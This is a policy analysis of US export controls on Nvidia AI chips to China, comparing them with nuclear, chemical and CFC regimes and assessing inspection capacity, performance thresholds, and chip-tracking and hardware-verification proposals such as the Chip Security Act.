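In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, which stopped the trade. Nvidia had already sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. It then took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and supplies it had promised to buy. Much of this cost arose because the decision was sudden, since the H20 was legal when Nvidia placed its orders.

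The Trump administration reversed course in July and said it would grant licences. In August it agreed to do so in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Sales hardly recovered, because the Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20. In December President Trump said that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, which has a total processing performance of about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20.

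The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the H200 decision into law on 15 January 2026. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse such sales. It now reviews applications case by case for the H200 and for similar or weaker chips, provided that they were already on sale in the United States. An exporter has to meet these conditions, among others:

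- **Volume:** Shipments of a product to China and Macau may add up to no more than 50 percent of the processing performance of that same product shipped for use in the United States.
- **American supply:** The exports must not delay any American customer's order for advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make chips of similar or better quality for American users.
- **Customer screening:** The buyer must have procedures to keep military and other forbidden users away from the chips, including over a network.
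- **Testing:** An independent American laboratory must check every shipment, on American soil, before it leaves for China. It may test a sample from each batch.

The 50 percent cap can permit large exports of older chips, because BIS counts all American shipments since the product first went on sale. If Nvidia had sold a million units of a chip in the United States over several years, it could apply to send 500,000 to China, even if American customers had since switched to a newer one.

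The first two conditions are mainly meant to protect American buyers and America's lead in computing power. Neither the NSG nor the Australia Group sets a quota of this kind. Because chips were in such short supply, BIS had to consider the harm from allowing a sale as well as the harm from refusing one.

The testing condition also routes chips made in Taiwan through the US on their way to China. The US government charges a 25 percent tariff when the chips enter the United States, so it now collects money from a trade that it restricts on security grounds. That revenue gives it a reason to approve sales that is unrelated to their safety.

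### What Nvidia actually sold

Sales under the rule were much smaller than it allowed. Washington approved ten Chinese companies as buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Each could buy up to 100,000 H200s, according to *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网). Together they could have bought a million.

In the quarter to July 2026, H200 sales to China were less than 1 percent of Nvidia's $89.0 billion in data-centre revenue. They rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter to October, about 2 percent of data-centre revenue. On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said that the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had left them out of its forecast. She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

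China's government had been refusing to approve large imports of H200s because it wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, although Chinese companies were short of computing power. About 600,000 of the chips were sitting in Hong Kong as a result, according to two people whom Reuters quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

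The figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Epoch AI estimates that this generation of chips sells for about $25,000 on average, which would make the stockpile worth $15 billion. Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters came to less than $3.3 billion, enough for about 130,000 chips. Reuters' sources may have overcounted, Nvidia may not yet have recorded most of the chips as sold, or many of them may have reached Hong Kong by some other route. Whichever explanation is right, Beijing was limiting licensed sales more tightly than Washington was by late 2026.

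A supplier that loosens its controls to regain revenue may get little of it back if the buyer's government is also refusing the chips. None of the three older arrangements faced quite this problem. Iraq and Pakistan wanted as much as they could get, so they were limited by what suppliers would sell.

### Who pays on the buyers' side

Lawful buyers in China have paid much higher prices because of the shortage. By the end of October 2026 a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan there, or about $0.9 million. That was around three times the price a year earlier, one person told Reuters. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which American rules still keep out of China, cost more than 20 million yuan. American controls account for only part of the increase, because Chinese import limits and rising demand also pushed prices up.

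Most of the people hurt by a broad restriction on chips would have no connection with the most advanced AI. Epoch AI points out that companies other than the top AI labs use much of the world's AI computing power. These users would object, as ink makers would if the Australia Group made them all wait months for solvent. High chip prices also reward smugglers, which makes the restriction harder to enforce.

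Export controls harm friendly countries in a different way. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that Washington's reversals have made it difficult for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan their own industries. This seems right, and it matters more for a group of supplier states than for a country acting alone. A member that turns away customers under a policy that lasts only a few months will be less willing to do so again.

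### How many chips would someone have to check?

The burden on officials depends on how many chips go abroad and how many separate buyers receive them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. Shipments began in late 2024, so this is roughly one year's total.

Most of them never left the United States. From customs records, Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up there and about 10 percent in China, which leaves 18 percent for everyone else. Without China, the share for everyone else is 18 ÷ 90, or 20 percent. If Blackwell chips followed the same pattern, then:

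3,000,000 × 0.20 = 600,000 chips went to other countries in a year

In the early 2020s BIS had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad. It completed between 1,000 and 1,500 end-use checks a year for all kinds of controlled goods, confirming that each good was where it should be and that the buyer was using it as promised. With a dozen officers, each would have had to keep track of 50,000 Blackwell chips.

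Inspectors can check many chips in one visit. Nvidia sells most Blackwells in racks of 72, so 600,000 chips fill about 8,300 racks. Covering them all would take 60 visits if every foreign buyer had a data centre with 10,000 chips, but 8,300 if every buyer had a single rack. The higher figure is more than five times the number of visits BIS made for all goods combined. The real number lies somewhere between, and small buyers and resellers account for most of the inspection work.

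One visit is also not enough, since an owner can move the chips the next day. Chatham House names Malaysia and Singapore as places smugglers have allegedly used to send chips to China, and it expects rising demand to make enforcement even harder. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power chip companies sell each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, though the number of chips to check grows more slowly. For example, shipments of Google's own AI chips rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, while their combined computing power doubled.

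Licensing takes less work than inspection. BIS handled around 40,000 applications a year for all goods in the early 2020s, and it expected the January 2026 rule to add only about 100. One application can cover tens of thousands of chips. Applications under the rule take a long time to judge, however, because officials have to examine the buyer's security, its screening of customers and the exporter's sales figures. A few dozen specialists could plausibly handle a few hundred of these applications a year, but not one from every business that wants a rack of chips.

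The older clubs could restrict goods at small cost to themselves because they refused few sales and left most trade alone. A chip club can do the same if it concentrates on a few destinations and on large shipments, and if it pays for many more inspectors. A thousand inspectors at $300,000 each would cost $300 million a year, about what Nvidia's data-centre business takes in every six hours. It is less clear whether supplier states could bear the lost revenue. This has been easy during a shortage, but no government has yet had to keep chips from a large market while its own companies had unsold stock.

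## Can a club police a chip whose dangerous use looks like its ordinary use?

However many inspectors a chip club hired, it would have to tell them how to recognize dangerous use. A rack of chips training a model to read hospital scans looks much like one training a model to design a nerve agent. The nuclear, chemical and CFC rules each had to separate permitted from forbidden use, and each did it differently.

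### How the older regimes draw the line

Nuclear inspectors work from a "significant quantity", which the IAEA defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone could make one bomb. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or enough highly enriched uranium to contain 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Uranium is highly enriched once uranium-235 makes up 20 percent of it, while most reactor fuel contains 3 to 5 percent. The significant quantities allow for losses in manufacturing, so they are somewhat higher than a bomb needs. The Nagasaki bomb, for example, contained about 6 kg of plutonium.

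Plant operators keep accounts of their material, and inspectors check them by weighing containers, taking samples and measuring enrichment from the radiation that uranium gives off. For each period they work out:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is rarely zero, because instruments are imprecise and some material sticks in the pipes. This matters most at large plants. Japan's Rokkasho plant is designed to separate about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year. A 1 percent error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities, so inspectors at such a plant also rely on cameras, seals and continuous monitoring.

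Nuclear material also carries traces of its past. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation. Inspectors' samples from the site showed that it had separated plutonium several times.

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons by their purpose, because industry needs many of the same substances that weapons makers do. Under the treaty, any toxic chemical or precursor is a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. It covers chemicals that aren't on the treaty's schedules, including ones that nobody has invented yet. Waterworks disinfect drinking water with chlorine, for example, but the treaty's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped it on Douma as a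 chemical weapon in 2018.

Inspectors can't observe what a plant intends to do with a chemical, so the treaty also requires declarations and allows inspections above set quantities. A plant has to declare a Schedule 3 chemical if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors can make routine visits if it makes more than 200 tonnes. For thiodiglycol, which is in Schedule 2, the limits are 1 tonne and 10 tonnes. Inspectors compare the equipment and output with the declaration and can test samples for chemicals that should not be there.

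Governments hardly needed to check how people used CFCs, because a CFC molecule does the same damage whether it escapes from a spray can or a refrigerator. The few exceptions included asthma inhalers, for which the parties granted exemptions, and chemical plants that turned CFCs entirely into other substances. Even secret production left evidence. In 2018 scientists reported from air samples that CFC-11 emissions had been rising for several years, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

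### No dangerous amount and no trace

Chips have no equivalent of the "significant quantity" used in nuclear safeguards, because the amount of compute a dangerous model needs depends on the model. At the 30 percent efficiency assumed earlier, one H100 performs about 9.4 × 10²¹ operations in a year. Training a general model with 10²⁶ operations in that time would take about 10,700 H100s. A specialised biological model that needs 10²³ operations, more than AlphaFold 2 needed, would take 11. A limit low enough to catch the specialised model would also apply to thousands of universities and small companies, but that model would escape any limit set for the general one.

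A chip also keeps no lasting record of its work. A company could use a rack for a hospital's model in the morning, a weapons simulation in the afternoon and part of a frontier training run overnight. An inspector who arrived the next day would find the same rack in the same condition. Inspectors in North Korea could use samples to work out what had happened years earlier, but a data centre contains nothing comparable to sample.

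Quantity is also a poor guide to a chip buyer's intentions. An order for hundreds of tonnes of thiodiglycol from a small textile firm is suspicious, but an internet company that orders 100,000 AI chips has an obvious commercial reason and can still use them for something else later.

### What regulators can measure instead

Governments have had to fall back on what they can observe, such as the speed of a chip or the size of a cluster. These features narrow down what officials need to look at, but they don't identify a dangerous use.

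Nearly every chip above the American performance threshold of 4,800 TPP has harmless uses, and buyers can combine many chips that fall below it. The 3 million weaker graphics cards that Chinese companies ordered in 2026 would add up to a great deal of computing power.

**Cluster size.** Since October 2022, American rules have restricted the supply of chips for any supercomputer in China, defined as a system that performs at least 100 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers within 41,600 cubic feet. About 1,500 H100s would reach that speed. The American executive order of 2023 set a much higher threshold for reporting clusters, 10²⁰ operations per second with fast links between machines, or about 100,000 H100s. A cluster half that size would have been exempt from the reporting rule for clusters, yet it could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 78 days.

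Limits on cluster size also assume that training happens in one place. Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on machines spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Those models are small, and nobody knows whether the method can scale to frontier models.

**Training compute.** The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold than the order's 10²⁶ operations for reporting a training run. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Training compute is a closer measure of what a model can do than a count of chips, but Ansari points out that regulators depend on developers' own figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

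The total is also a fairly loose guide to ability. Further training on a narrow subject typically takes less than 1 percent of the original compute and can add abilities the original model lacked. A model can also do better if it uses more computation on each answer, which the training total doesn't include. As algorithms improve, models trained with less compute than a fixed threshold become more capable. Crossing 10²⁶ is a good reason to test a model but weak evidence that the developer is doing anything wrong.

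Cloud companies can check **the user's identity**, as banks do, before renting out large numbers of chips. They can also ask who owns the customer and what it plans to do with the chips. This is probably the most useful of the five measures for a supplier club, because many of the club's rules concern particular countries, armies and companies. But it can't reveal what an approved customer does afterwards. It also works badly if cloud companies don't share information, since a customer refused by one can go to another.

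Software can estimate what kind of job a cluster is running from its power use, network traffic and processor load. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy across ten kinds of model. Suppose 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training, and a classifier is right 95 percent of the time about both training and other jobs. It would find 95 of the 100 training jobs, but it would also flag 495 others. Researchers have not systematically tested how well these classifiers work when customers try to disguise their workloads.

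Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only separate training from other work, not identify which training is dangerous. American rules on rented chips already depend on finer distinctions, since they exempt recommender systems, which choose the posts or products a user sees next. Power use is even less informative. Training BLOOM, an open-weight language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, and a climate simulation can use as much.

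### Catch-all controls and what an exporter knows

If officials can't tell how a buyer will use a good, they can make the exporter responsible for asking. Governments adopted catch-all controls to do this after buyers learned to buy goods just outside the control lists. In December 1990 President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, which required a licence for unlisted goods if the exporter knew they were going to a chemical, biological or missile project. Germany, whose companies had helped to build Libya's plant at Rabta, tightened its own law at about the same time. The European Union adopted a common rule in 1994, and the Australia Group added one to its guidelines in 2002, two years before the NSG did.

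Unless a government warns the exporter, control depends on what the exporter knows. American law counts awareness that a dangerous use is highly probable as knowledge, so an exporter can't protect itself by deliberately not asking. BIS also publishes warning signs, such as a customer who won't explain what a product is for or whose business doesn't need it.

Catch-all controls suit goods for which an unusual order is easy to recognise. For instance, they could have covered the inverters that Pakistan bought for its centrifuges, because few buyers of lift parts need such high frequencies. Brockmann wants the Australia Group to make more use of controls that don't depend on lists, especially for know-how, which is hard to describe in a list entry.

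BIS has applied the same idea to AI. In May 2025 it warned that exporters may need a licence for chips if they know that the buyer will train a model for Chinese military intelligence or for weapons of mass destruction. Exporters probably won't usually know this. Any large company might want AI chips, and the manufacturer often sells to a server maker, which sells to a cloud company, which rents the chips to someone else. The cloud company is best placed to notice a forbidden use, but its customers' code and data are normally confidential.

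A seller may not know where its chips are. The US government suspects Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, of helping China to obtain restricted chips, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). If the suspicion is right, a close business relationship with the manufacturer did not guarantee where the chips would end up. A catch-all control is still worth having because it lets a government stop a sale when its intelligence agencies learn something the exporter doesn't know, but for most sales nobody has that information.

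### Technical substitutes for an inspector

Engineers could design the chips, or the software that runs them, to provide some of the missing evidence. Ansari rated how close each of 20 proposals is to working. The proposals are for monitoring chips, verifying claims about them or enforcing rules on them, and the table gives a selection. "Near-term" means a proposal needs engineering work but no fundamental research.

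| Mechanism | What it could establish | Readiness in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Which chips are at a site | Deployable |
| Cloud billing records | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Deployable |
| Workload classification | Whether a job resembles AI training | Deployable if the customer cooperates |
| Customer identity checks | Who is behind an account | Near-term |
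| Software location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Secure on-chip metering | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research and development |
| Attestation of large training runs | Which program the chips ran, or facts about the run | Needs research and development |
| Approval of each large run by several governments, using cryptographic keys | That all of them agreed to it | Speculative |

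The tools that can be deployed now show who has the chips and roughly how busy the chips are. Most of the tools that could show how much training someone had done, or what kind, need years of work. Ansari finds that the mechanisms an international treaty would need most are also the least mature.

Usage metering would work like an electricity meter. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but Nvidia designed them to help engineers find faults, and they are not secure against the chip's owner. One proposal for a secure meter would add 10,000 small security blocks to each chip, each with 40,000 transistors. The total of 400 million transistors is 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100. The meter would therefore take up little space, but it may take too long to deploy. An estimate that Ansari cites allows 18 months to four years for development and another four years before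 enough of the chips are in use. If chipmakers had started in 2026, enough would be in use some time between late 2031 and 2034.

Attestation is a signed statement from the chip. Nvidia builds a secret key into each H100, which the chip can use to prove which software it has loaded. In principle, a developer could use a more advanced version of attestation to prove that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model or the data. But Nvidia designed the H100's version to protect customers' secrets in the cloud, and extending the proof to a whole frontier run is hard because the run uses thousands of chips working together.

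The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It would put a second processor beside the AI chip, inside a case that reveals tampering. This processor would monitor the data and instructions going in and out, produce claims about them that others could verify, and possibly block operations that broke an agreed rule. The design is called flexible because governments could update the rules later.

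A meter is only useful if the countries relying on it trust whoever made it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rival states could design the device together, or that each bloc could make its own security processor and the device would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors would oversee the factories and take finished devices apart at random. If they tested one in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one of *n* compromised devices would be:

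1 − 0.999ⁿ

This comes to less than 10 percent for 100 compromised devices, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99 percent for 5,000. Sampling would therefore be good at exposing a scheme large enough for frontier training, but poor at exposing one the size of a small laboratory. Aarne and Petrie accept that some actors would still get small amounts of compute, but think the system could govern the most powerful models. That aim is reasonable, but it leaves out the specialised biological model that needs only 11 chips.

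Ansari argues that tampering with these devices should leave evidence, which is the standard nuclear inspectors use, so the devices don't have to be impossible to break. Even a government with an excellent laboratory would find it impractical to open and alter thousands of chips one by one. A flaw introduced at the factory is a greater danger because it could affect every chip in a production run.

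### Location checks become a product, and perhaps a law

Location checks are the most developed of the newer proposals. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs a reply with its secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives two milliseconds after the message was sent, the signal has travelled at most 600 km there and back, so the chip is within 300 km of the server. Slow networks can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but several servers in different places give a better estimate.

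Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that location verification is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That may not be precise enough to tell Singapore from the neighbouring part of Malaysia, but it is easily precise enough to tell either from Shanghai.

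On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software already covers more than 100,000 processors and combines the timing of signals with other data from the servers. Nvidia has given no starting date. It also plans to check sites in person, according to *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (Udinmwen, 2026).

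This is a real improvement on a written promise from the buyer. But the company doing the checking also sells the chips, and it would lose a customer by reporting a violation. The IAEA doesn't have this conflict of interest because it doesn't sell reactors. A supplier club that relied on Nvidia's software would need its own access to the results and the right to make its own visits.

Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, which would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of verifying that exported AI chips have not gone to forbidden destinations. On 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval its supporters needed to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act was not yet law on 5 December.

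The bill is more flexible than descriptions of it as a tracking law suggest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would accept regular audits at the buyer's site, certificates from an American company that keeps control of the chips, timed signals, or another method that the Commerce Department approves. A later version, which a House committee passed in March 2026, would give the department up to a year to impose the requirement. If Congress passes that version in December, exporters might not have to comply until late 2027.

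Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the bill asks for "periodic" audits, when inspectors need to come at random or at short notice. Rehman is a blogger who disclaims legal expertise, but the point is sound, because an owner who knows the date of a visit can have the right number of chips in the building that day. The Commerce Department could fix this in its regulations, since "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits.

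Industry has mainly objected that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia staff privately told him that tracking was feasible (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that software checks are infeasible, though they have not yet run on millions of chips.

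A better objection is that tracking could drive customers away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* raises the possibility that foreign governments will distrust tracked chips and buy elsewhere. The concern has some basis, since China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain alleged security risks in the H20. But at present most buyers can't get comparable chips in large numbers elsewhere. The bill's drafters also seem to have taken the worry seriously. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the draft excludes consumer hardware and forbids features that would disable a chip without due process.

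### Can safeguards make it safe to sell AI chips?

Nuclear suppliers sell reactors and fuel to countries they don't fully trust because inspectors have a good chance of noticing if material goes missing. Still, safeguards have a mixed record. Iraq had accepted them on all its nuclear material but ran a secret weapons programme anyway, at a time when inspectors concentrated on declared sites. North Korea's false declaration came to light, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006. Safeguards can warn other governments, but the outcome then depends on how those governments respond.

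Existing safeguards could support a narrower promise about chips, namely that they are still at the agreed site and still belong to the agreed owner. This would be very useful if the aim is to keep chips out of a particular country or away from its army. A club could start now to require location checks, surprise visits and a report of every resale as conditions of sale. It could also refuse to sell more chips to a buyer that broke these conditions, though the buyer would keep the chips it already had.

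The same safeguards can't verify a promise about use. If a supplier agreed to sell chips for medical research but not for weapons design, it would have almost no way to check that the buyer had kept its word. Material accounting makes a nuclear sale safer because a bomb needs kilograms of material that inspectors can measure, but a data centre can switch to forbidden work with every chip still in place. Until secure metering and attestation work across whole clusters, a club should sell AI chips only if it would accept the buyer using them for any purpose.

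## Can a control list keep pace with chips that are replaced every year or two?

If a club can't control how buyers use AI chips, it has to decide which chips to sell, and for that it needs a list. The older clubs had an easier job because the goods on their lists hardly change. Uranium-235 sustains a chain reaction for the same physical reasons as it did in 1945, and a molecule of CFC-11 has one carbon atom, three chlorine atoms and one fluorine atom no matter who makes it. Manufacturers do find new ways to make these goods. Brockmann and Héau report that in 2023 the NSG updated its entries on equipment for producing heavy water, which some reactors use to slow down neutrons, although heavy water itself hadn't changed.

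AI chips change much faster. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia processors released since the mid-2000s and found that speed on 16-bit numbers doubled every 1.43 years (*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, 2026). At that rate, the leading chip in four years will be about seven times as fast as today's. Nvidia has also cut the time between generations from two or three years to about one, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank IFP.

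Most of the TPP figures below are calculated from chip speeds given by IFP. The speed for Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, comes from Glenn K. Lockwood, an engineer who keeps public notes on supercomputer hardware, and the B300 figure is inferred from comparisons by Del Sozzo and colleagues. Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can read its own memory.

| Chip | First sold | TPP | Multiple of the 4,800 threshold | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) |
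|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 2022 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| A800 (for China) | 2022 | 4,992 | 1.04 | 2.0 |
| H800 (for China) | 2023 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| H20 (for China) | 2024 | 2,368 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 2024 | 15,832 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| B200 | 2024 | 36,000 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| B300 | 2025 | about 56,000 | 11.7 | 8.0 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 140,000 | 29 | 22 |

TPP exaggerates some of the recent gains. It is calculated by multiplying speed by bit length, so two operations on 4-bit numbers count the same as one on 8-bit numbers. The whole increase in TPP from the B200 to the B300 comes from faster 4-bit arithmetic, and the two chips are equally fast on 8-bit numbers. In late 2025, IFP knew of no leading company using the extra 4-bit speed to train a large model.

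### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits

The American rule of October 2022 required a licence only for chips that had a total processing performance (TPP) of at least 4,800 and links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's A100 just met both thresholds, so the company reduced the link speed to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the A800. It then did the same to the much faster H100 to make the H800. The H800 didn't need a licence because its links were below the threshold, even though its TPP was more than three times the limit.

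Slow links hold up training because chips working on the same model constantly exchange results. Programmers can partly get around this by arranging the work so that the chips exchange less. The Chinese company DeepSeek reportedly did this with a few thousand H800s. BIS itself concluded that the modified chips had "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*.

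A year after the first rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced a replacement. BIS dropped the condition on links and added performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2023) explains that this was to stop buyers from combining many small chips into the equivalent of a restricted one. The H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is:

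15,832 ÷ 814 ≈ 19.4

If Nvidia had cut the design into quarters, each would have had a TPP of 3,958, which is under the threshold, but its density would still have been 19.4.

The new rule had two levels, with the exact numbers below reported partly by Export Compliance Daily:

- An exporter needed a licence for a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
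- For somewhat weaker data-centre chips, the exporter could notify BIS, which had 25 days to decide whether to demand a licence. This level covered a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

Nvidia built the H20 to fit under both levels. It disabled much of the processing power of the H100's silicon, which gave a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400, and a density of 2.9, just under 3.2. As a result, Nvidia didn't even have to notify BIS. It began shipping the H20 about four months after BIS announced the rule.

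The second rule limited performance for training much more effectively than the first, since the H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's total processing performance (TPP). Still, Nvidia had a legal chip designed around the limits for roughly 25 of the 30 months between October 2022 and April 2025. The government then required a licence for the H20, though it later agreed to license even the H200.

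### A fixed threshold gets stricter by itself

Nvidia's workarounds succeeded because BIS limited particular specifications, and Nvidia could reduce those while keeping others high. The age of the limits had little to do with it. If a limit stays the same while the best chips improve, the restricted country falls further behind.

Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that in 2025 the best chip in the United States had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, the best chip Nvidia could freely export to China. Permission to sell the H200 cut the gap to 3.54 times, but it has already grown to 8.8 times with Rubin on sale. The gap in performance for the same money is smaller, because weaker chips are cheaper. Del Sozzo and colleagues put it at 5.16 times for the H20, so a buyer with enough money and electricity could make up part of the difference by buying more chips.

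A fixed threshold eventually covers ordinary goods. In 1999 Apple boasted that American export rules treated its new Power Mac G4 desktop as a supercomputer, and the US government soon raised the limit. By October 2023 the AI chip rules covered some of the fastest gaming chips, and BIS asked exporters of those chips to notify it.

In November 2026, BIS set another limit that will become outdated as chips improve. A data centre can rent Chinese companies up to 12 million TPP of computing power without a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s but only about 86 Rubins, not many more than the 72 in a single rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia enterprise GPU and CPU roadmaps* lists a further version of Rubin for 2027, and one rack of those may well exceed the limit.

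### Why the limits missed memory bandwidth

The H20 is far slower than the H100 at arithmetic, but it reads its memory faster, which makes it a good chip for running models.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. Suppose a model has 70 billion weights and stores each in 8 bits, so that they take up 70 gigabytes. If the chip is answering one user, memory bandwidth limits it to about:

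- H20: 4,000 ÷ 70 ≈ 57 tokens a second
- H100: 3,400 ÷ 70 ≈ 49 tokens a second

Each token takes about 140 billion operations, so the H20's processor could produce more than 2,000 tokens a second if the memory supplied data fast enough. Instead, the processor is idle most of the time, so a faster one would make almost no difference. Cloud companies answer many users at once, so they can use each reading of the weights for several answers. Processor speed then matters more, but SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, says memory bandwidth is still often the limit.

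Training is different because the chip processes many thousands of tokens together. It does a huge amount of arithmetic each time it reads the weights, so processing speed is usually the limit. BIS wrote its 2023 limits to capture chips for AI training, as the law firm Baker McKenzie explains, so it measured processing speed. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory, but only when sold separately, not when already packaged with a processor.

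In April 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used a letter to impose a licence requirement on the H20 and any chip that matched its memory bandwidth. Its January 2026 rule also uses memory bandwidth, allowing case-by-case review only for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. These limits are just high enough to include the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The tariff on the same trade is narrower still. JD Supra's *A Mixed Bag of Chips* reports that one of its two categories covers chips with a TPP between 14,000 and 17,500 and memory bandwidth between 4,500 and 5,000 gigabytes a second. That category comes close to naming the H200, and it will need replacing when the H200 goes out of production.

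### How long a club takes to change its list

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could make these changes quickly because it didn't need anyone else's agreement. It also imposed the 2022 rule before hearing from the public. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), BIS argued that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts and equipment. It then took a year to work through the comments, including a complaint that only a small group of experts could understand the rule.

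The NSG and the Australia Group change their lists by consensus, usually at a yearly meeting. So does the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states formed in 1996 to coordinate exports of conventional arms and dual-use goods, including electronics. Its list would be the most natural place for AI chips, but CSIS estimates that adding an item can take up to three years even in good conditions. A proposal made when the H100 came out in 2022 might therefore have succeeded in 2025, the year of the B300, and each member would still have had to change its own law.

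Consensus can be slow even without Russia. In March 2018 attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed in secret. The Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong, added Novichok precursors to its list in February 2020, almost two years later. In November 2019 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention agreed to add the agents to its schedules, and the change took effect the following June. A delay like this leaves a gap in chemical controls, but the new entry is still useful because the molecules stay the same. Nvidia went from the H100 to the B200 in about the same time, so an entry written for a particular chip could be out of date before it was adopted.

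Russia's membership has made Wassenaar much slower since the invasion of Ukraine. Significant proposals from the United States' allies failed there in December 2022, according to Wolf and Weinstein's *Authority for Plurilateral Controls and a Multilateral Export Control Regime Are Needed*. In 2023 Russia reportedly blocked American proposals on quantum technology. The Netherlands wanted to propose controls on advanced chipmaking equipment that year, but its trade minister expected Russia to block those too. Members did agree on smaller changes to the list, including new entries for equipment that makes certain electronic components.

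Expelling Russia would not be enough to make Wassenaar the chip-control group Washington wants, because the arrangement's founding document says it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Members could list AI chips for all destinations and then each refuse licences for China, but they couldn't agree on an entry that applied to China alone.

### Matching controls outside the clubs

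Governments can also avoid the veto by agreeing on controls privately and writing them into their own laws. Wolf and Weinstein doubted in 2023 that most American allies had the legal power to control much beyond the clubs' lists. CSIS finds that they generally can add items on their own, though it says enforcement capacity and willingness to act also matter. Two cases from 2023 support CSIS on the legal point. The Netherlands restricted chipmaking equipment that June under a public security clause in European law, and Japan restricted 23 types of equipment the same year under a 1949 law. Both governments were responding to American controls from October 2022, and they acted in much less time than the three years Wassenaar took.

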